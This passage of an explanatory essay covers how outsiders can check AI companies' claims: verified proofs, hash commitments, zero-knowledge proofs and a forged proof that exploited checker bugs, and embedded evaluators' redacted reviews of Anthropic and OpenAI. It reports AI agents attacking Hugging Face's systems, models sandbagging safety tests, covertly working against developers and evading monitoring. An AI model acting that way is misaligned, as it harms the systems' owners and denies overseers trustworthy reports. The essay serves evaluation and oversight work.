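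To settle the dispute, an investigator would need the prompts, the researchers' messages from 1 September onwards, and a record of what each person had heard about the pair's work. She would also need logs of what the agents had read and who had opened Buckmaster and Alpöge's Codex sessions. She would have to know which account settings applied to those sessions, and whether any text from them had entered a training set, with or without the pair's names. If none had, the suspicion about Codex would be over. Otherwise, she would still have to work out whether the text had made any difference. The most direct test would be to train a second model without the text and repeat the whole effort, but that would cost millions of dollars and might give a different result by chance.

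OpenAI has reasons not to publish all of these records. The training data and internal messages would interest competitors, and other customers' work could be mixed in with the pair's. An outside investigator could inspect the records under an NDA that allowed her to publish her conclusion.

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Buckmaster's statement mentions an NDA. Buckmaster described his work with Alpöge as a personal collaboration without any institutional agreement. He also published a detailed account of his calls with OpenAI, which suggests he had not promised to keep them secret. OpenAI doesn't say whether the pair would have had to sign anything before seeing the prompts.

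Alpöge's position is less clear, since an Anthropic employee would ordinarily owe the company some duty of confidentiality. Torres reports that Alpöge called the timing of his Riemann announcement "subject to a constraint to respect", which he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership. The constraint could be many things besides an NDA. The people who checked the Riemann proof could download it from the internet, so they did not need Anthropic to give them access, and Anthropic could not require secrecy in return.

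### A discovery that no program can check

No program can verify the enzyme discovery that Anthropic announced in September 2026. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, and to confirm that it behaves as the company reports, a laboratory has to make the protein, measure the reaction and rule out contamination. A researcher in Copenhagen also questioned whether the discovery was new. Measuring the enzyme can't settle that. Someone has to compare it with known proteins and earlier papers, then judge how close a match must be before the discovery stops counting as new, and two careful biochemists with all the data could disagree about that.

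Lean doesn't check whether a proof is new either, so it would accept one copied from a 1950 journal. But a mathematician who doubts that a published proof is new can compare the whole argument with older work. For an enzyme, the evidence may include laboratory records and a history of the search that only the company holds. If those stay confidential, specialists have to judge the discovery largely from the company's description.

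### Whether a checked proof is enough

Some mathematicians object to treating even a correct proof as finished if nobody understands it. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) accuses AI companies of putting technical validity ahead of "accountability, clarity, accessibility, and understanding". It says no human can reasonably claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that it is correct.

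The point about certainty is the weakest of these. Human referees have never offered full certainty, and they don't test every step of a long proof as the kernel does. A proof that people can read may still be wrong. Torres describes an example from the day Alpöge released his proof, when the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and a specialist had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

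In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he calls this basically an appeal to authority, because he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. By that standard, most mathematicians don't know most of the theorems they use. They trust referees and colleagues, and usually can't repeat a referee's work in an afternoon. But anyone with a large enough computer can rerun a Lean check, using a program whose author has no connection to the company.

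The Association for Human Mathematics also objects that scientists must now entrust their research to machines that AI companies control. This is a fair objection to how these proofs were produced, since outsiders can't use the models. It applies much less to checking them, because Lean is open-source and people outside the AI companies wrote several of the checkers. Sutherland and Rubinstein used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run their checks, but the proof-checkers determined whether the proofs passed. A sceptic can repeat the runs without Claude.

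The objection about understanding is harder to answer. Mathematicians want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly because they hope its ideas will solve other problems, and few will find those ideas in 17 million lines of code. Still, a verified proof gives them something reliable to work from. On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable edition of about 300,000. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted the shorter version.

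Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide to the proof with help from several AI models. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen assumptions stated in classical language. It proves none of them outright, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for the hardest parts. Alpöge has said he intends to explain the argument properly, but he considered the 60,000-page version too unreadable to post. Posting it with a warning might still have helped, since mathematicians could have searched it for the ideas behind the code, using AI tools if necessary.

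## Cryptographic evidence for results that stay hidden

Anyone can check the Riemann proof because Anthropic's mathematician published the whole file. A company that wants to keep its file secret can still use cryptography to give outsiders some evidence about what it contains. Because those outsiders never see the file, they don't need to sign an NDA and can criticise the evidence freely.

### Hash commitments

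A hash function turns any file into a short code. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code.

Suppose the electrolyte company wants to be able to show next year that it had its recipe today. It writes the recipe in a document, m, picks a long random number, r, and publishes H(r, m), the hash of the two together. Next year it releases r and m, and anyone can recompute the hash and see that it matches. Without r, if the document contained only the name of the company's best additive, a rival could hash the name of every known additive until one matched.

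An opened commitment proves that someone had the document, unchanged, when the hash appeared. It gives no evidence that the document is true, since a company can also hash a faulty proof or an invented measurement. A company can also commit to "the conjecture is true" and "the conjecture is false" separately, then open only the one that turns out to be right. Readers therefore need to count the commitments that a company never opens.

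Commitments work better for predictions. Isomorphic Labs could publish a hash of its predicted binding strengths before an independent laboratory measured the actual values, then reveal the full list once the measurements were done. The laboratory would work without seeing the predictions, and the company couldn't revise them to fit the results.

Anthropic has used commitments on a large scale for undisclosed software flaws. When it announced its Claude Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026, over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, so Anthropic published commitments and promised to release the details once the flaws were patched. In May it launched a public ledger of hashes.

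By 2 November, the ledger held 7,349 entries. Anthropic (2026) doesn't report how many it has opened. The closest figure is from the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 entries marked "fixed", about 3% of the total, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic has probably opened all of these, because it names the affected software project only when it opens an entry, and Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, could count the projects behind the 202 entries marked fixed in September. Anthropic may also have opened entries that aren't marked fixed, so 217 is more likely a minimum than an exact count.

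Some press reports treated 217 as the number of repaired flaws, but KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic counts 629 flaws that the software's maintainers have patched. Anthropic's policy is generally to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full details, which may explain part of the gap. But Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found ten overdue entries in June, still sealed after the policy's 90-day limit.

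The dates in the ledger are weaker evidence than they look, because Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records, and it can be earlier than the date the company computed the hash. To prove that a hash existed by a certain date, an outsider needs a copy of the ledger that someone saved by then. By September, Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, so the earliest date an outsider could prove might be months after the discovery.

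The ledger makes it harder for Anthropic to hide its mistakes, because the company never removes a hash. VulnCheck counted 419 withdrawn entries and more than 1,600 duplicates. However, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that if the company withdraws an entry before opening it, the public sees only the hash and the date. Outsiders then can't tell whether the finding was wrong or Anthropic only edited the description, which produces a new hash and a new entry.

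The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Sealed hashes can't answer that complaint, because a hash doesn't show whether the finding behind it is correct. In May, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received five "confirmed" findings from Mythos, and only one proved to be a vulnerability. Anthropic could have published hashes of all five, and readers couldn't have told from the hashes which one was real.

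### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof gives evidence that a claim about a hidden file is true. Suppose a company has found a route through a public map of 1,000 towns that visits every town exactly once and returns to the start. Such a route can be extremely hard to find but is easy to check. The company can convince a checker that it has one, without showing it, by repeating this procedure:

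1. The company secretly shuffles the towns' names and redraws the map. For every pair of towns, it publishes a separate hash commitment to whether a road joins them.
2. The checker tosses a coin.
3. On heads, the company opens every commitment and reveals how it shuffled the names, and the checker confirms that this is the public map. On tails, it opens only the commitments for the roads on its route, and the checker confirms that they form one loop through all 1,000 towns.

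A company with no route could commit to the real map and fail on tails, or commit to a false map containing a loop and fail on heads. It can't prepare for both, so its chance of passing each round is at most one-half. With a new shuffle and a new toss each time, its chance of passing 20 rounds is at most (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

Cryptographers require three properties of such a procedure:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true and both sides follow the rules, the checker accepts it.
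- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, a cheat has only a tiny chance of persuading the checker.
- **Zero knowledge:** the checker learns nothing except that the claim is true. In this example, she sees either a shuffled copy of a public map or a loop through meaningless names, and she could have drawn either herself.

A published proof has no checker to toss the coins, so the company derives the tosses from a hash of its own commitments. This technique, called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, means the company can't choose them. But it can retry in private as often as it likes, and a computer would soon succeed in cheating if each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance. Published proofs therefore aim for a chance of around 1 in 2¹²⁸ per attempt.

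### Tests on secure hardware

Proving every step of a long computation takes a lot of computing power, and running a large AI model involves an enormous number of steps. It takes less computing power to run the test on a chip that both sides trust and release only the score.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could provide cryptographic evidence of a model's score. A tamper-proof case would hold the AI chip and a second processor, which would control everything going in and out. The company would send in its model encrypted, and an evaluator could also encrypt the questions. The second processor would then sign a statement of the score with a private key stored inside the case. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase the key so that nobody could use it to sign false scores.

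Cryptographic evidence would have let Epoch AI test models without revealing its FrontierMath problems to whoever ran them. But nobody outside would see the model's answers, so faulty questions would be even harder to notice. Petrie and colleagues also warn that a developer could train a model to do badly on a safety test, and they call preventing this a very difficult open problem.

Their 2025 report was a proposal, and they expected that early versions might have to compromise on security. Chips that encrypt the data they process already existed, but they couldn't yet protect a job spread over several AI chips, which large models require. A checker must also trust the device's maker, whereas she can check a zero-knowledge proof on her own computer.

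### Google's hidden circuit

In March 2026, Google used zero-knowledge proofs for an important result in quantum computing. Google didn't present the result as an AI discovery, but the case is a good test of whether a company can prove a scientific claim while hiding the evidence.

Bitcoin, Ethereum and many other systems rely on elliptic-curve cryptography. Each user has a private key, which is a large number, and a public key, which is a point on a curve computed from that number. An ordinary computer can't practically compute the private key from the public key. A large enough quantum computer could do so with Shor's algorithm, which has been known since 1994. To plan their defences, people need to know how large that computer must be. Researchers usually measure this in logical qubits, which are the computer's error-corrected memory, and Toffoli gates, which are slow operations that largely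 determine the running time.

Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, found a way to cut the resources needed for the attack about tenfold. He had published similar improvements before, but this time people objected that publishing might help attackers more than defenders. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), including Gidney, compromised in their white paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. They published an estimate of the resources the attack needs, so that people would start replacing vulnerable systems, but kept the circuits secret. They worried that an estimate without evidence would look unscientific and could itself damage confidence in cryptocurrencies, so they backed it with zero-knowledge proofs.

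The proofs cover only one step of the attack, called point addition, which combines two points on the curve. Google had two circuits for it:

| Circuit | Qubits, one point addition | Toffoli gates, one point addition | Qubits, full attack | Toffoli gates, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 1,200 | 90 million |
| Fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 1,450 | 70 million |

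Google proved upper limits for one point addition. Readers can calculate the figures for the full attack from a published formula. The attack needs 28 point additions, each with table lookups that add 3 × 2¹⁶ gates. For the first circuit, that gives (2,700,000 + 196,608) × 28, or about 81 million gates, below the stated 90 million. Press accounts sometimes confuse the two sets of figures. Bischoff, for example, says in *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs* that breaking the encryption takes 1,175 qubits and just over two million gates.

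Google also estimated that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could find a key in about nine minutes. The proofs don't cover that estimate, which depends on assumptions about future hardware.

To produce the proofs, Google wrote a program that read a secret circuit and simulated it on 9,024 inputs. The program derived the inputs from the circuit, so Google couldn't pick easy ones. It checked every answer, counted the qubits and gates, and published a hash of the circuit. If a circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, about 1 in 2¹³⁰. Shor's algorithm can tolerate a 1% error rate. Google ran the program in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a simulated computer that proves a program ran and gave a certain output without revealing its input, in this case the circuit.

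### The forged proof

About two weeks later, on 17 April, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof for a circuit that seemed to beat both of Google's. The circuit supposedly used 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Google's original checking software accepted the proof, even though a quantum circuit can't do the multiplications in point addition without Toffoli gates.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how Keegan Ryan, a researcher at the company, exploited two bugs in Google's program.

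The first flaw was in the gate counter. Every instruction in a circuit has a code from 0 to 17 that identifies the type of gate. Google's program didn't check that the codes were in this range, presumably because producing a proof already takes a lot of computation and checks add more. The compiled program looked up each code twice, first to count the gate and then to carry it out. Ryan found invalid codes that skipped the count but were still carried out, so the program counted none of the almost six million Toffoli gates in his circuit.

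The second bug let Ryan use a gate that no real quantum computer could run. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and running it again undoes the change. Google's program didn't check that the three qubits were different. Quantum gates have to be reversible, but when Ryan used the same qubit for all three, the gate reset it to 0 and destroyed the old value. This let him build an ordinary, non-reversible circuit, which is much easier to make small. He still had to save 113 more qubits to match Google's better figure, which he did by combining two known versions of Euclid's algorithm.

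The cryptography worked as intended. The forged proof correctly established that Google's program had accepted some hidden input, but the program should have rejected that input. A reader of a Lean proof faces a similar risk when the formal statement doesn't match the theorem in the paper.

The forgery meant Google's first proofs were no longer good evidence, because someone without an efficient circuit could have produced them. It didn't show that Google lacked one, and Trail of Bits says Google's scientific claims are unaffected. Google fixed the program, and its April white paper contains new proofs for what it says are the same two circuits. The circuits' hashes are different because Google changed how it calculated them, but readers can check the old hashes against the earlier version of the code.

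Ryan could find the bugs because Google had published its simulator and instructions for generating proofs. If Google had kept the checking program secret as well, or shown it only to people under an NDA, the bugs might have remained. The repaired program could still contain other bugs. Babbush and colleagues also acknowledge that their proof system relies on elliptic curves, so a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge the proofs.

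### How long the secret lasted

André Schrottenloher, a researcher at Inria in Rennes, published circuits with similar resource requirements on 1 June, about two months after Google's announcement. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, congratulated him and explained that the main ideas had been in the Google team's earlier papers. One of those papers, on a different quantum algorithm, described a way to multiply numbers using fewer qubits, and multiplication is the most resource-intensive part of point addition. Schrottenloher read the papers, made the connection, and slightly reduced the number of Toffoli gates. His circuits also gave outsiders a reason, independent of the checking program, to believe Google's figures.

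Others kept improving the open circuits. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) describes work from ECDSA.Fail, a public challenge in which people and AI agents try to reduce the resources needed for point addition. By September, the challenge had produced an 825-qubit circuit, according to *ECDSA.Fail* (2026). But it needs about 489 million Toffoli gates for a single addition, roughly 180 times as many as Google's low-qubit circuit.

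Gidney now thinks the team should have published openly, because such secrets are unlikely to last or are dangerous to keep. He argues that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and in a field as small as quantum computing it could multiply their number a hundredfold. Researchers also find a problem easier once they know it has a solution. And criminals or hostile governments learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details.

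These objections apply to announcing a secret result with or without a proof. If Google had published its estimates without the proofs, it would have attracted the same attention and given sceptics less reason to believe the estimates. The proofs let people check the computing resources needed for one step before the method was public. But replacing the world's elliptic-curve cryptography will take years, so a two-month delay gave defenders very little extra time.

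Trail of Bits adds that a result is much easier for other researchers to build on when they have the details, which defenders need too. It recommends using a zero-knowledge proof to show that a fix is urgent, followed by full disclosure.

### Which claims can be proved this way

A company can use a zero-knowledge proof for any claim that a program can check from a file. For example, it could prove that it has a formal proof of a published theorem without revealing any of the formal proof's contents. Mathematicians would then know that the theorem was true, but they wouldn't learn the ideas behind the proof. Producing the zero-knowledge proof could take a great deal of computation if the hidden file ran to millions of lines.

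Anthropic could also, in principle, prove that it has an input that crashes a certain program, which would be much stronger evidence of a software flaw than a hash. But it would have to name the program or describe it closely enough for the claim to be meaningful, and attackers would then know where to look.

Provenance is harder to prove. A company could prove that a hidden log records 40 attempts, but not that the log is complete, because the company might have made another 400 on other machines. Secure hardware could count the attempts made on particular chips but would not record work done elsewhere, including hints that a mathematician gave the model's operators in conversation. Novelty is also poorly suited to cryptographic proof, since specialists have to compare the result with everything already known.

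Laboratory findings can't be proved this way because the program processes only the data it is given. The electrolyte company could prove that a hidden file of measurements gives an average conductivity above the announced figure, but not that the measurements came from the electrolyte or that anyone had made them. A zero-knowledge proof about the hidden data behind the disowned MIT preprint would have been valid even if every number had been invented. An instrument that signed its own readings would make it harder to invent data, but someone could still put the wrong sample in it.

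## Evaluators and employees: who may publish what they saw inside a company

Some claims, such as "Our models are safe enough to use" and "AI has doubled the speed of our research", can't be put in a file for a program to check. They depend on internal documents, unreleased models and what the staff know, so an outsider has to work inside the company to check them. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who does this, with access close to an employee's. How much the public learns from her work depends on her publication rights, the contract terms on who may publish findings, who reviews them first and what is removed.

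### From the contract to the published report

An AI company usually picks its own evaluator. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluations typically happen when a leading AI company volunteers or pays for one, and that the company controls the terms in both cases.

Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley that also tests advanced AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for an assessment at Anthropic that autumn,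 but it got free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Other companies have also given METR access and free use, which it relies on for both research and evaluations. This is a milder conflict of interest than a fee, but an evaluator that falls out with a company could still lose access it needs.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long warned of catastrophic risks from AI.

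Once the parties agree on access, the evaluator investigates and drafts a report, which the company reads before publication. In August 2026, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, published an investigation of the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face's systems. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that the investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had access to more than a thousand logs of the agents' actions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. After reading its comments, the investigators also revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They said the report identified any other omissions relevant to their conclusions.

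Readers can take a deletion into account if the report marks it, but a change of emphasis is harder to account for, because moving a finding from the summary to an appendix leaves no gap in the text.

Evaluators sometimes soften a report before the company asks. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from a pilot with several AI companies, METR acknowledges that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also offered companies a "silent exit", which presumably meant that one could withdraw without METR announcing it. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for disclosure in future. Such candour is unusual, and readers of other evaluations should probably assume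 that those involved similar compromises.

If an evaluator and a company disagree about a redaction, the company generally decides. For METR's autumn assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR couldn't overrule it, but could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

### The September promises and the October talks

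In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would also have embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and it soon promised them "editorial independence". The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for the companies.

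In private, however, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people familiar with the talks, cited on 13 October in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies held this position until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past it.

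Anthropic and OpenAI both gave Reuters a different account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what methods to use, what to conclude and what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could disclose when the cuts were large.

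Anthropic's exception for new firms matters a good deal because most firms were new to embedded evaluation, which had barely begun. Since the right to approve a report includes the right to block it, the exception would be easier to defend if it covered only factual errors and ended on a fixed date.

Companies have a strong case for some control over what evaluators publish. An embedded evaluator may learn how much computing power a company gives each project, which training methods it has tried and which of them failed, and she keeps that knowledge after she leaves. Even one sentence in her report, such as a statement that a particular technique produced most of a model's improvement, could save rivals months of experiments. She also bears none of the loss if she misjudges what a rival would find useful, so it is reasonable for the company to check the draft.

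There is also a safety argument for secrecy. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors. It also worries about helping other developers move faster. Evidence that AI is speeding up research at one company may well reveal how the company did it, so anyone who fears that AI is advancing too quickly has a reason to keep such evidence from the company's rivals.

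Finally, a company that can't protect its secrets may let evaluators see less. The public may learn more from an evaluator who sees nearly everything and publishes half of it than from one who can publish everything but sees only what the company has already made public.

These arguments support removing particular facts from a report, but they give a company much less reason to control the report's conclusions. A rival gains little from learning that a company's safeguards are weaker than it claims. The difficult cases arise when what companies regard as crucial intellectual property overlaps with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters can happen. The size of a training run, for example, could be both a trade secret and a clue to what the model can do.

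The negotiators discussed two ways to prevent leaks without editing reports: having company staff watch the embedded teams, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Employees might speak less freely to an evaluator while a colleague watched. A ban on simultaneous work would inhibit employees less, but it would shrink an already small pool of experts and wouldn't stop an evaluator from moving to a rival as soon as her work ended.

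On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team had six people, with company hardware and workspace, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. However, a company can still remove much of a report's evidence if it keeps the right to redact.

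OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's unusually detailed description of its terms. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether its models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether its safeguards would notice. They will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but may not ask them to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

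Apollo also agreed not to publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI from an evaluator who mistakes gossip for fact. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a month and kept no record. If OpenAI declined to attest to this, Apollo could report the refusal, but readers might never learn what the engineer said.

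Mowshowitz considers the four assessors good choices but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because each assessor gets the access its project needs, not the access an employee has. METR's first alignment assessment, for example, covers a single training run, although that run is OpenAI's largest of its kind and METR can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work may make the models safer without giving the public much independent verification.

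### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models between February and July. One section concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low".

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supported that estimate with three claims. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they couldn't do much harm unnoticed, and that severe hidden misalignment was also unlikely. It also argued that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. If one of these claims is wrong, the company can still rely on the others, provided they are sound.

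METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

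The contract allowed Anthropic to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that its feedback slightly changed their wording and methodology but not their conclusions. They had begun work before Anthropic announced its new arrangements, and they expected different terms in future.

The criticism of Anthropic's reasoning is the easiest of these conclusions to check, because anyone can read the public report and decide whether its arguments rule out misalignment. Outsiders can only partly check the judgement about limited capabilities, because they can test the released models but not the unreleased ones that the report also covers.

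She can't check the judgement about monitoring without the withheld examples, but she has good reason to believe that they supported METR's criticism. METR had nothing obvious to gain from inventing a criticism, and Anthropic, which had the same examples and a veto, let it stand. She knows much less about how serious the weakness was. The examples might be a few minor lapses or evidence that a determined model could escape notice for weeks.

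METR also worked only from Anthropic's document. Someone reading a company's internal report can find weak arguments and failures the company knows about, but not failures it has missed. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in an automated filter relevant to chemical and biological weapons. If Anthropic had still not known about the gap in August, someone who read only the report would not have known about it either.

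This review was critical, so Anthropic evidently doesn't block every criticism. But the veto means that readers see only the reviews a company allows, and they can't tell from one published review whether a harsher one exists.

### An assessment with most of its evidence removed

METR had much better access for its next project. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

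On 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The published evidence includes an estimate that Anthropic's version of a capabilities index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With all developers' models included, the figure was 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

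METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details might help rival developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

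The table is an improvement on an unmarked omission. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February report, found no specific redactions to comment on. But the public still couldn't see much of the evidence, because Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarised. METR didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the details.

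METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. Other specialists would be most useful in this situation because they might interpret the same evidence differently. The estimate of "about twice as fast" is therefore best treated as the considered opinion of well-informed people, which the scientific community has not checked.

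Outside review under a confidentiality agreement is still better than relying on Anthropic's public report alone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of what the company wrote in August. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

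The fuller version was less reassuring than the public one on both monitoring and research speed. Two examples from one company don't establish a pattern, and a company can have honest reasons to withhold such details, since describing how a model evaded monitoring could help someone else evade it. But someone who has read only the public version of a risk report would be wise to assume that the full version is somewhat more worrying.

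An evaluator who has read both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report can help by judging the redactions. METR (2026) did this in March for Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, assessing the redactions against four criteria. Nobody has publicly done the same for the November assessment. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. A week later Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee either the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

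### Proposed standards for access and independence

Two papers from 2026 propose rules that would leave fewer terms to individual contracts. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and to interview staff. How much auditors see would depend on which of four levels of assurance the audit is meant to provide. The first level matches the best practice of January 2026. The second, which Brundage and colleagues set as the near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to achieve the third or fourth level.

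METR's October review, which relied entirely on a document Anthropic wrote, would rank near the low end of this scale. METR's eleven weeks inside the company were closer to the second level, at least in access.

Kalkar and colleagues are more concerned with what a finding covers. They propose independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that would check an AI system against set criteria and issue their findings whether favourable or not. Each finding would apply to a particular version and use of the system. The record would also list what the evaluator hadn't reviewed and explain how that limited the conclusion. Under this rule, METR would have had to explain what evidence it lacked even if Anthropic had preferred it not to.

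Both papers propose ways to make evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial relationships, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate the people who pay from the people who evaluate, and worry that embedding could make it normal for companies to set the terms. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, so they know the practical problems well, but their employers would get more work if companies adopted their plan.

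Neither paper fully solves the problem of redactions. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors and publish redacted reports, while boards, executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full version. A regulator with the full METR assessment could have told the House of Commons whether the redactions were fair. Kalkar and colleagues list how to protect proprietary information in published findings as a subject for further research.

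Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require large AI developers to have annual independent audits of catastrophic risk from 2028. California has created an official designation for verification organisations but doesn't require companies to use them. Until the Illinois law takes effect, a company that dislikes an evaluator's terms can usually decline the evaluation.

### What employees may say

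Employees know more about the company than any visiting evaluator, and evaluators depend on them to explain which records matter. Employees also have more to lose by speaking, because the company controls their jobs and often much of their wealth.

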